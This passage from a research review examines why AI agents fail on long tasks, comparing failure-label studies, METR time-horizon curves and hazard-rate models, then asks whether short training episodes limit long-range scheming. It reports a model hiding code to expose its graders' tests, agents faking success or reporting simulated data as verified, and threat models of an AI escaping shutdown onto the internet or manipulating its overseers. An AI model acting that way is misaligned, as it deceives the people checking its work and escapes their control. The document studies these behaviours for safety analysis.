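GPT-4 mostly got stuck repeating actions that had failed, and o1 mostly gave up. Poor planning was not the main problem for either model. The fall in repeated actions from GPT-4 to o1 is too large to plausibly be chance, but the rise in giving up is less certain. The shares add up to 100%, so when one kind of failure nearly disappears, the others make up a larger proportion. Excluding failures from repeated actions, GPT-4 gave up in 8 of 19 (42%) and o1 in 16 of 30 (53%), a difference that could easily be chance. The tasks o1 failed were also harder, because it completed more of the easy ones.

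In a much larger study, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) conclude that planning and memory failures dominate on long tasks. They built a benchmark called HORIZON from tasks on websites, in a computer's operating system, in databases and with two simulated robot arms, which they lengthened by inserting steps that an agent could not skip or by joining several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet produced 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed, and a language model assigned each failure to one of seven categories.

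| Setting | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | 5.1% in total |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | False assumptions 7.5% |
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limits 6.2% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instructions 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limits 15.1% |

"Environment" here means that something around the agent changed or broke, or that the agent failed to notice a change. "Instructions" means that the task was unclear or the agent missed part of it.

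HORIZON's planning category is broader than planning as defined earlier. It includes badly chosen or badly ordered steps, but also execution errors, which are single wrong actions under a sound plan, such as a command with a syntax error. The shares in the table combine both kinds.

The robot-arm figure is especially weak evidence. The agent had to write out every action before the arms moved, so it couldn't see the results and correct its mistakes. In one failed plan, an arm picked up a cube and then tried to grasp a second one without putting the first down, which an agent that could see the arm might have noticed. In the operating-system tasks, where the agent reads the output of each command before choosing the next, planning errors account for just over a third of failures.

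The paper's breakdowns are also inconsistent. The shares by setting imply that planning errors caused about 51% of all failures, while the shares by model imply 57%. In one chart, memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 27.5% of failures, but the shares by model imply about 15%.

### Does the mix change as tasks get longer?

Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a shift towards planning and memory failures as tasks lengthen. Their figures plot success against task length but break down the types of failure only by setting and by model, so they do not show this shift. The study would also have produced few failures on short tasks for comparison, because on websites and in the operating system they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already completed every time.

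The case for memory is even weaker. Between 11% and 12% of HORIZON's failures come from memory limits, where the agent loses information that no longer fits in its context. GPT-5-mini accounts for more than 90% of these. Memory limits make up 18.3% of its failures and 2.2% of Claude's. HORIZON separately counts cases where the agent forgets an instruction that is still in the context. The shares for each model imply that these make up at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's.

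Another large study found even fewer memory failures. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs by models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Of these, 1,851 were command-line tasks, 565 were software repair and 102 were biological data analysis. A step counted as a mistake if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Only 1.2% of the 6,967 mistakes in the command-line and software repair runs were failures of memory.

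Part of the difference may come from how the two studies sort the same behaviour. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a long history. The information they needed was still in the context, but they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. HORIZON's rules could class this as forgetting, while TRAVERSE's rules could class it as drifting off task, which belongs to planning, or as repeating an action.

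Rahman and colleagues also divided each run into thirds, which gives the nearest available evidence on whether the mix of mistakes shifts. Planning and reasoning errors together made up 39% of mistakes in the first third and 33% in the last. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, rose from 41% to 45%. Errors in setting up tools mostly came early, and errors in checking the work or declaring it finished mostly came late. There is no sign here that planning matters more as the work goes on, though a late stage of a run is not the same as a longer task.

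### What starts a failure?

Two people independently marked the first mistake in each of Rahman and colleagues' runs, and a third settled disagreements. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. In a typical sequence, an agent might misdiagnose a bug and then issue a string of commands that fail because the diagnosis is wrong. Most of the mistakes in that sequence would be counted as faulty actions, even though the misdiagnosis caused them.

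The 46% of first mistakes classed as reasoning or planning include false beliefs, such as assuming that a function exists when it does not. An agent can hold a false belief and still order its steps well. The 46% is a share of the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake, and 343 of those runs still succeeded. A further 588 runs, about 43% of all failures, failed with no single turning point. Even if every first mistake in reasoning or planning had proved fatal, such mistakes would have started at most 38% of all failures.

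After its first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, it never noticed the mistake. When it noticed, an error message had usually alerted it. It caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

Mistakes also came in clusters. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. In software repair, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

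Self-conditioning and real damage may both contribute to this clustering, since commands that depend on a broken file will keep failing. But some clustering would appear even if no mistake caused another. Weak models on hard tasks make more mistakes than strong models on easy ones, so a wrong step in the pooled data is partly a sign that the run was likely to contain many mistakes anyway. Comparing steps within runs of the same model on the same task would help separate these explanations.

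### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

Whether agents noticed a mistake was a poor guide to whether they fixed it. In software repair, they overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. In command-line work, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A coding agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong, even if it never realizes that it misread the problem, and can confirm its repair when the test passes.

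Within each kind of work, agents recovered almost as often when they had not noticed the mistake as when they had. The recovery rate in software runs was 76% in both cases. In command-line work, it was 18% when they had noticed and 16% when they had not. A language model judged whether the agent had noticed, and the researchers describe the findings on recovery as directional. Mistakes that agents notice may also be more serious, which would hide some of the benefit of noticing. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that recovery is mainly a problem of detection.

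Wang, Wen and colleagues describe in more detail how the repair fails. They studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly answering research questions. In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the original error before the failure became visible. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on the evidence. No agent mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one of these runs, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified.

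In 29 runs, an agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem. The agents usually responded by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan changed the next action but not the belief that had caused the problem, so the team repeated the same loop in another form. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents recover. TRAVERSE's 30.5% is the better figure for that, because its runs include successes.

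In 56 of the 95 runs, going back to an earlier state would not have been enough, because the team would have followed the same faulty plan, task description or stopping rule again. This fits the earlier experiment with rewinding agents, in which much of the benefit came from a note on what they had learned from the failed attempt.

The findings on planning and recovery are compatible. Mistakes in reasoning or planning often put a run on the wrong course, and the run fails if the agent doesn't correct the belief or strategy behind them. This adds to the three-state model that a repair may have to change the plan as well as the files.

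### How reliable are the labels?

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between labellers, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels in TRAVERSE for a run's first mistake are fairly reliable, because the two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. The labels for the type of mistake are less reliable. Language models assigned them, and two models reached 0.66 on the ten broad families but only 0.30 on the fine categories.

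For HORIZON, two experts labelled 40 failed runs with an agreement of 0.61. Agreement between the model that labelled the full set and one human annotator was 0.84 on 40 runs. This supports the common categories, but 40 runs are too few to test the rare ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude label every run and have no figure for its agreement with humans. As a partial check, they compared the step where Claude placed the start of each error with an existing human label of the decisive step. The two were within one step in 59% of 88 runs. In most of the others Claude's step was earlier, which is expected if the decisive step often follows from an earlier error.

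Language models are poor at finding where a long run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested six, and the best located the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed command-line runs. The best results rose to about half when answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct. HORIZON's labels may be more accurate than this suggests, because giving a whole run one broad label is easier than finding the exact step. But a model that cannot find the first mistake is likely to label one of its consequences instead.

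One of HORIZON's seven categories is for early mistakes that accumulate over a run, yet the judge chose it for only 0.1% of failures in the operating system and for none elsewhere. Accumulating mistakes are common in TRAVERSE. HORIZON's figures may be so low because, if each run gets a single label for the nearest cause, the label covers only one error in a chain.

Runs with the same failure label can also have very different original errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues found 44 runs in which an agent checked the work incorrectly. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 runs and an invented fact in 16. In six, one agent had passed the wrong task to the others. The remaining six began with a misread observation or a faulty task description. A better checker might help with all of these, but it would have to look at something different in each case.

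The agents may not have caused some of the failures. In one part of the data that Wang, Wen and colleagues used, 26 of 58 runs had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the scaffold then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The original labels named the agent that had made the blocked request as the cause in only 4 of the 25 runs and named another agent in the other 21.

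Counting mistakes rather than runs can also make lack of persistence look less important than it is, because an agent can issue dozens of invalid commands in a run but normally stops only once. TRAVERSE contains 189 mistakes in ending a run, such as giving up early or declaring unfinished work done. They make up only 2.7% of all mistakes. The coding and command-line data contain 1,088 runs with at least one mistake, and mistakes in ending affected at most 17% of those runs, which would be the share if each came from a different run.

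### Failures of judgement

Poor judgement is a third possible cause of failure, alongside bad planning and weakness in the narrower skills. A researcher can carry out a sensible plan, fix every bug and still produce work of little value because the question was dull or the main result went unnoticed. Failure records are poor at revealing this, because labellers look for wrong steps and every step in such a project may be defensible. Some of TRAVERSE's failures without a turning point may be cases of poor judgement, although many weak decisions about ordinary coding would look the same in the records.

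Agents show signs of the problem when they have no automatic check on their work. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to find relevant information themselves. They also found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that took people equally long. Rahman and colleagues found agents that faked success by writing placeholder solutions or simulating a finished run, most often in open-ended scientific tasks.

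Neither study measured judgement directly. An agent that forges a result may know what a good one would look like, and an agent that misses relevant information may lack persistence rather than judgement if it stopped searching too soon. To isolate judgement, researchers would have to ask experts to grade finished work that contains no technical errors.

### Why counts cannot choose the repair

Suppose every failure in a set of runs begins with a planning error that the agent never repairs. Counting first mistakes would attribute all the failures to planning, while counting unrepaired mistakes would attribute them all to recovery. Making half as many errors helps about as much as leaving half as many unrepaired, so neither count shows whether to work on planning or recovery.

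In 779 of TRAVERSE's runs, the agent made an identifiable first mistake and failed. By a rough estimate, preventing half of the first mistakes in reasoning and planning would avoid about 180 of these failures, assuming that such mistakes lead to failure as often as others do and that the runs then succeed. Raising the recovery rate from 30.5% to 50% would avoid about 220. These estimates are close, so the better choice depends on how hard each improvement is to achieve, which the counts don't show.

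The first estimate is probably too high, because an agent that avoided its first mistake might still have failed because of another. In 34 of the 95 runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure.

### What changes when researchers intervene

An intervention changes one thing and measures how many more tasks succeed. *SokoBench* did this for planning, using simplified Sokoban puzzles. Reasoning models did consistently worse once a solution needed more than 25 moves. The researchers then gave them software that checks and solves planning problems written in a standard formal language, but performance improved only modestly. The solver should have helped more if searching for a plan had been the only obstacle. The models still had to describe the puzzle correctly to the software, which is a likely source of the remaining errors.

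Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to find mistakes in records of runs. To test the value of better checking, they used it to pick the most promising of several finished attempts at a task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The agents did not change, so they had already produced more good attempts than their single-attempt scores suggest. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten leading agents in which making more attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had worked.

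Scout, though, chooses the better of several finished runs rather than helping an agent recover during one. This works on a benchmark where every attempt starts afresh, but it would be less useful to an agent that has already spent two days and most of its budget on a single project. Rahman and colleagues suggest flagging a mistake while the run is still in progress, but they did not test this. They found that agents that noticed a mistake recovered no more often than those that didn't, which is a reason to doubt that a warning alone would be enough.

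The number of times a type of failure appears in these records can be a poor predictor of how much training to fix it will help. In the training experiments described earlier, records of failed runs would have contained many uncorrected mistakes by both the robot model and the tool-using agents. Practice at recovery made the robot model much better at correcting its mistakes but hardly changed the tool-using agents.

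As a more direct test, researchers could restore each saved run to just before its first mistake and give the agent a correct plan. They could also restore it to just after the mistake and give the agent either a warning alone or a warning and a repaired state. Continuing each version several times, along with a copy given no help, would show how many failures each kind of help prevents. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimated from the records which safeguards would have caught each error, but they have not rerun the agents with those safeguards.

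## What can the fall in success with task length tell us about its cause?

Labelling failed runs is slow, and labellers often disagree. Success rates are much easier to collect, and METR has them for many models on tasks of known length. Some researchers have tried to use the fall in success on longer tasks to work out whether errors accumulate and whether agents repair them.

### How METR measures the 50% time horizon

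METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the curve passes through 50%, and β sets how steeply success falls.

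The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A task also has to be one coherent job, so METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

METR's suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. The expanded version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Errors in the human times may also distort the results. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for these errors could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to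 60%.

The table gives some of METR's estimates on this suite. The figures for the Claude models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
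| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same runs. In its June evaluation of that model, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

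METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This is more direct evidence of poor judgement than the failure records provide.

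### A constant chance of failing

The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next unit of a task, given that it has not already failed. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. This is the compounding formula from earlier, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

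The model also predicts how long tasks can be at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. But a constant hazard does not imply poor recovery, because better recovery lowers the hazard and can still leave it constant. In the three-state model from earlier, an agent that repairs three-quarters of its errors has the same half-life, and almost the same curve, as one that makes a quarter as many errors and repairs none.

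People's results did not fit the model as well. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. At a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%, but it was above 20%. (Ord gives 6.25% as the predicted rate at 12 hours, but squaring the rate at each doubling gives 0.4%.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also noted that the data combine people of different abilities. If the weaker people fail mostly on shorter tasks, successes on longer tasks come mainly from the stronger people, and the combined rate falls more slowly.

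### A falling chance of failing

Hamilton (2026) replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. With a 50% horizon of h, the chance of success is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model tested. The value was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply when the 50% horizon is one hour.

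| Hazard | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (κ = 1.5) | 92% | 50% | 14% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 84% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Falling, as for some agents (κ = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 35% | 20% | 9% |
| Falling, as for people (κ = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 41% | 31% | 22% |

For the same horizon, an agent with a falling hazard succeeds more often on long tasks than one with a constant hazard, but less often on short ones. With a one-hour horizon, an agent with a constant hazard would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about 52 seconds, while one with κ = 0.6 would reach it only on tasks of about three seconds.

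These results led Ord to conclude, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that agents probably do not have a constant hazard after all. Hamilton interpreted the results to mean that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go, and that people do this better. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no lower, so Hamilton argued that developers may need to train models specifically to reduce their hazard over the course of a task.

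If the hazard does fall during a task, better recovery is only one possible reason. A steady repair rate lowers the hazard throughout the task without making it fall as the task goes on. The hazard would fall if the agent got better at avoiding or repairing errors as it worked, perhaps because it came to know the project. It would also fall if the riskiest decisions came first. If most failures came from choosing the wrong approach in the first few minutes, for example, the agent's main weakness would be planning.

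The data also do not clearly favour Hamilton's Weibull curve over METR's. Each curve was the better fit for seven of the 14 language models. The two nearly coincide around the 50% horizon but differ widely for very easy and very hard tasks. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's.

### Why different tasks can look like a falling hazard

METR's curve combines different tasks, and some are much harder than others that take people just as long. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these differences in difficulty alone can make the hazard appear to fall.

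Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but tasks come in two equally common kinds. Its half-life is four hours on the easy kind and 20 minutes on the hard kind. Its average success rate is then 78% at 15 minutes, 48% at one hour, 36% at two hours and 25% at four. This is close to the row for κ = 0.6 in the table. The average falls quickly at first because success on the hard tasks drops quickly. The agent fails nearly all hard tasks that are two hours long, so beyond that length the average falls only as fast as success on the easy tasks.

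Let k be the shape of the hazard within a single task, like κ but without the effect of mixing tasks. Zhao proves more generally that, given a suitable spread of difficulty, any k of at least β can produce one of METR's curves with steepness β. A curve with β = 0.8 could therefore come from a hazard that falls slightly (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). All three can produce exactly the same curve, so more data on that curve would not distinguish them.

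Ord had mentioned the mixing problem in a 2025 footnote, and Hamilton had warned that difficulty and human time are hard to separate. Mixing may also explain why κ hardly changed as models improved. All the models attempted much the same tasks, so the spread of difficulty among those tasks would have affected every model's curve.

### Running the same task twice

Running each task more than once can reveal differences in difficulty that a curve of average success rates doesn't show. Suppose an agent's average success rate on one-hour tasks is 50%. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

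The same comparison can show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of an otherwise similar two-hour task, because both require getting through two hours of work. This holds even for a mixture. In the example with two kinds of task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, as does a single run of a two-hour task.

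If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is more dangerous than the first. Two separate one-hour runs avoid that second hour, so they are easier than one two-hour run. In general, succeeding twice at a task of length t is as hard as succeeding once at a task of length

2^(1/k) × t

The multiplier is 2 if the hazard is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises. For k = 2, the multiplier is about 1.41.

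### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, which include 41,629 runs from the first version of the suite and 24,008 from the second. The main concern was that runs started together might fail together because of a shared technical fault, so Zhao also made a comparison limited to runs from different batches.

None of the main tests showed a falling hazard. On the first version of the suite, the estimates for the five best models suggested a rising one. Their multipliers ranged from 1.18 (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) to 1.35 (Claude Opus 4.5), and every 95% interval was entirely below 2. GPT-5's multiplier was 1.23, so succeeding twice at a one-hour task was about as hard for it as succeeding once at a 74-minute task.

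The second version gave weaker results. Only five of its ten best models had enough runs in different batches, and the intervals for three of those were entirely below 2. The result also depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed, none of the ten best models had an interval entirely below 2. Across all the models with enough data, the median multiplier was about 1.7 on those tasks. On tasks with estimated times it was 1.97, almost what a constant hazard would produce.

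These conclusions rest on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent. A strong enough correlation would remove the evidence for a rising hazard, and comparing different batches does not help if the same fault affects all of them.
- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
- METR's form of curve describes the average success rate correctly.
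- METR's choice of which tasks to run more often did not depend on their difficulty in a way that changed with their length.
- A one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data cannot test this, because each task has only one length.

The last assumption matters most for identifying the cause of failure. Without it, the multiplier could be below 2 just because difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time, even if errors don't become more likely as the run goes on. A four-hour task might need an idea or a piece of knowledge that one-hour tasks rarely need, and an agent without it would fail however carefully it worked.

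METR's summary of GPT-5 fits this explanation. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A mixture like this lowers the multiplier even if the agent's performance doesn't get worse during a run.

### Does success fall faster than independent errors predict?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that it does. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks came in four lengths, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in all. With the simpler scaffold, average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones and about 50% on long ones, then stayed about level at 52% on very long ones.

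The argument that success falls faster than expected relies on two examples. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks have four times as many steps and errors are independent, it should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long tasks, but it succeeded on 22%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks. If errors are independent, it should succeed on about 29% of tasks twice as long, but it succeeded on 12% of medium tasks.

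Those two models are not typical. By the same calculation, six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks, one of them only negligibly, while eight did better than predicted on long tasks. The multiples of two and four are also assumptions, and human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The average score for completed subtasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

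The scaffold may also have made success fall faster on long tasks. It stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which would normally affect more long runs than short ones.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster fall to errors that lead to more errors. These could lower success if they made repairs harder as the run went on. But if one error is enough to fail the task, further errors make no difference. At the same overall error rate, clustering errors in fewer runs leaves more runs without any. If 1% of steps contain an error, 37% of 100-step runs would have no errors if the errors were independent, but 99% would have none if all the errors fell in the same 1% of runs.

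They also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. They take this as further evidence that errors lead to more errors, but it may instead mean that long tasks are harder from the start. Each task has only three to six subtasks, so the first subtask of a very long task may itself be a lot of work. If so, Zhao's reading of a rising hazard has a problem, because it requires a short task to be like the beginning of a long one.

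### Can these curves separate planning from recovery?

An agent might carry out its plans perfectly but often choose a hopeless approach, especially on long tasks. Another might always plan well but make random mistakes that it never repairs. Both would succeed less often on longer tasks, and their success rates could fall along the same curve.

Repeated runs help to distinguish the possible causes, because random mistakes should spoil some runs of a task and not others. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of those tasks. GPT-5's runs did so on about two-thirds of them. Random mistakes that go unrepaired could explain this only if tasks of similar length differed greatly in how many opportunities for error they contained.

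The agreement between runs suggests that much of the outcome depends on the task, but it does not show that planning is the problem. An agent might repeatedly fail a task because it cannot find a workable plan, because it lacks a necessary fact, or because it nearly always gets one step wrong, as some models did in Checker Jumping. It could also fail consistently because it recovers poorly from errors, if the task reliably leads it into the same error and it never repairs the damage.

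Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and deliberately inserted errors. For example, researchers could make separate tasks from the first hour, first two hours and first four hours of a single software project. They could then check whether agents fail more often per hour in the later stages, without mixing in unrelated tasks. Inserting the same error at different points would show whether it becomes harder to repair as the work builds up.

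Sinha and colleagues' running sum task already meets part of this standard, because its steps stay the same however long it lasts. Models that did not reason first lost accuracy as the task went on, which means that the hazard rose even though there was nothing to plan.

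## Can a developer keep an AI weak at long tasks by training it only on short ones?

Success curves and failure records have not yet shown whether agents mostly lack plans or mostly lack the narrower skills. A developer worried about AI safety might see either weakness as useful, because an AI that works well for an hour but poorly over a month would have trouble carrying out a month-long scheme against the people in charge of it. The developer could try to preserve that weakness by keeping every training episode short.

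The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Dangerous long-range plans require recovery, persistence, a grasp of late consequences and resource budgeting.
2. Short training episodes do not teach these skills.
3. The agent cannot get them from any other source.
4. Nobody can add them cheaply later.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%.

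### Why a limit might work

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain why long-range planning is the ability to worry about. If people can withhold an RL agent's reward, and the agent plans over long periods far better than they do, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it gets the chance. Bengio and colleagues would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. A summary with the same title from CHAI (2024), a research centre at Berkeley, adds that safety tests may not help, because testing whether a system would escape control may require giving it an opportunity to escape.

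*The Scale Problem in AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong no later than May 2022, makes the case that short episodes would keep an AI from becoming good at long tasks. It considers an agent that builds a model of the world by learning to predict recorded episodes of a fixed length. Episodes of 15 seconds could teach it how objects move and collide, but little about how people organise themselves politically. Some influences are also too slow to notice in a short episode. A quantity that grows by 0.1% a day changes by about 0.001% in 15 minutes, but by 44% in a year.

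An agent trained on 15-minute episodes might learn to reassure people and avoid obvious lies. It would not learn what might lead people to conspire against it later, or why it should hide evidence from someone who will look for it next year, so people would eventually realise that it was manipulating them.

The post's author saw a gap in this argument. An agent can build a long plan from short pieces of knowledge. For example, a train journey takes hours, but an agent that knows passengers move with their vehicle can work out where it will end up.

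One commenter went further and argued that time is a resource. An agent with a year to spend can retry, repair its mistakes or pay someone to help, so it may find some goals easier to reach in a year than in an hour. The author agreed that nobody should rely on the limit. Another commenter replied that rare events are also more likely to occur during longer plans, and short episodes almost never contain them. A recession that begins once a decade would begin during only one 15-minute episode in about 350,000, though an agent can also learn about recessions by reading about them.

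The deepest disagreement was over whether a developer could simply tell the agent to plan further ahead. That might be enough if the agent's model of the world is accurate, but the author thought short episodes would make it accurate only about things that visibly change within an episode.

### Dangers that do not need a long plan

The first premise holds for some dangers. An agent that spent months secretly gathering money and allies would have to survive many setbacks. But a commenter on the post pointed out that an agent could try to avoid shutdown by escaping onto the internet, which might take only 15 minutes, and deciding what to do next once it was out. The malicious software package described earlier, which ran on 15 real systems, didn't require a long campaign either.

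When retries are easy, an agent that can't recover from errors can also succeed by starting over, so poor recovery protects people mainly when they are monitoring the agent. Suppose a harmful plan works 5% of the time because the agent never repairs an error. If nobody notices the failures, the agent has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If people notice half of the failures and stop the agent the first time they notice one, its chance of ever succeeding is below 10%, however many attempts it is prepared to make.

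### Stretching short training

Whether short episodes teach the four skills depends on how the developer uses those episodes. Robots trained in short episodes that began just after a mistake learned to recover from it, while web agents trained with a tight step limit learned to stop too soon. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to avoid this problem in mathematical reasoning.

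They start from the same diagnosis, and add that if a model does continue past its training limit, its text often becomes repetitive, because it has never practised in that situation. Their method, RC, divides the work as follows:

1. The model reasons about the problem up to a fixed length.
2. It writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, covering what it tried and concluded.
3. The software discards the reasoning and keeps the summary.
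4. The model reads the problem and the summary, then checks, extends or abandons the earlier attempt.

The cycle can repeat many times, but no single stretch of reasoning is longer than those in training. The developers also saved summaries and started some training attempts from them, so the model practised working on the later parts of a problem without first producing all the earlier text.

A 4-billion-parameter model was trained with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 40% to nearly 70% as its budget after training grew to 512,000 tokens, 32 times the training budget. Wu and colleagues report that earlier methods usually stopped improving at three or four times their training budgets. The model also improved on science questions, although it had trained only on mathematics.

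This is good evidence that short training can produce useful persistence. It is weaker evidence that such training teaches a model to recover from mistakes in the outside world, because a wrong line of reasoning does no damage and the model can always go back to the original problem.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a model may get worse at long contexts if it trained on short ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. But Amodei was talking about how much text a model processes at once, and RC shows that an agent can work for a long time without a long context.

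### Where else the skills could come from

Human writing is the most obvious source of knowledge about long-term questions. *The Scale Problem in AI* notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was fairly good at such questions although it was trained only to predict the next word. People who write about a war or a company pick out what mattered over the years, so the model could learn this without long training episodes. The paper says that future agents might also acquire such knowledge, and that this might remove the problem. Today's agents that are built on language models already have this knowledge when they start training on tasks.

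Pretraining may teach a model how projects go wrong without teaching it the habit of noticing when its own project has gone wrong. But a prompt can supply part of that habit, as the check-again experiment with web agents showed.

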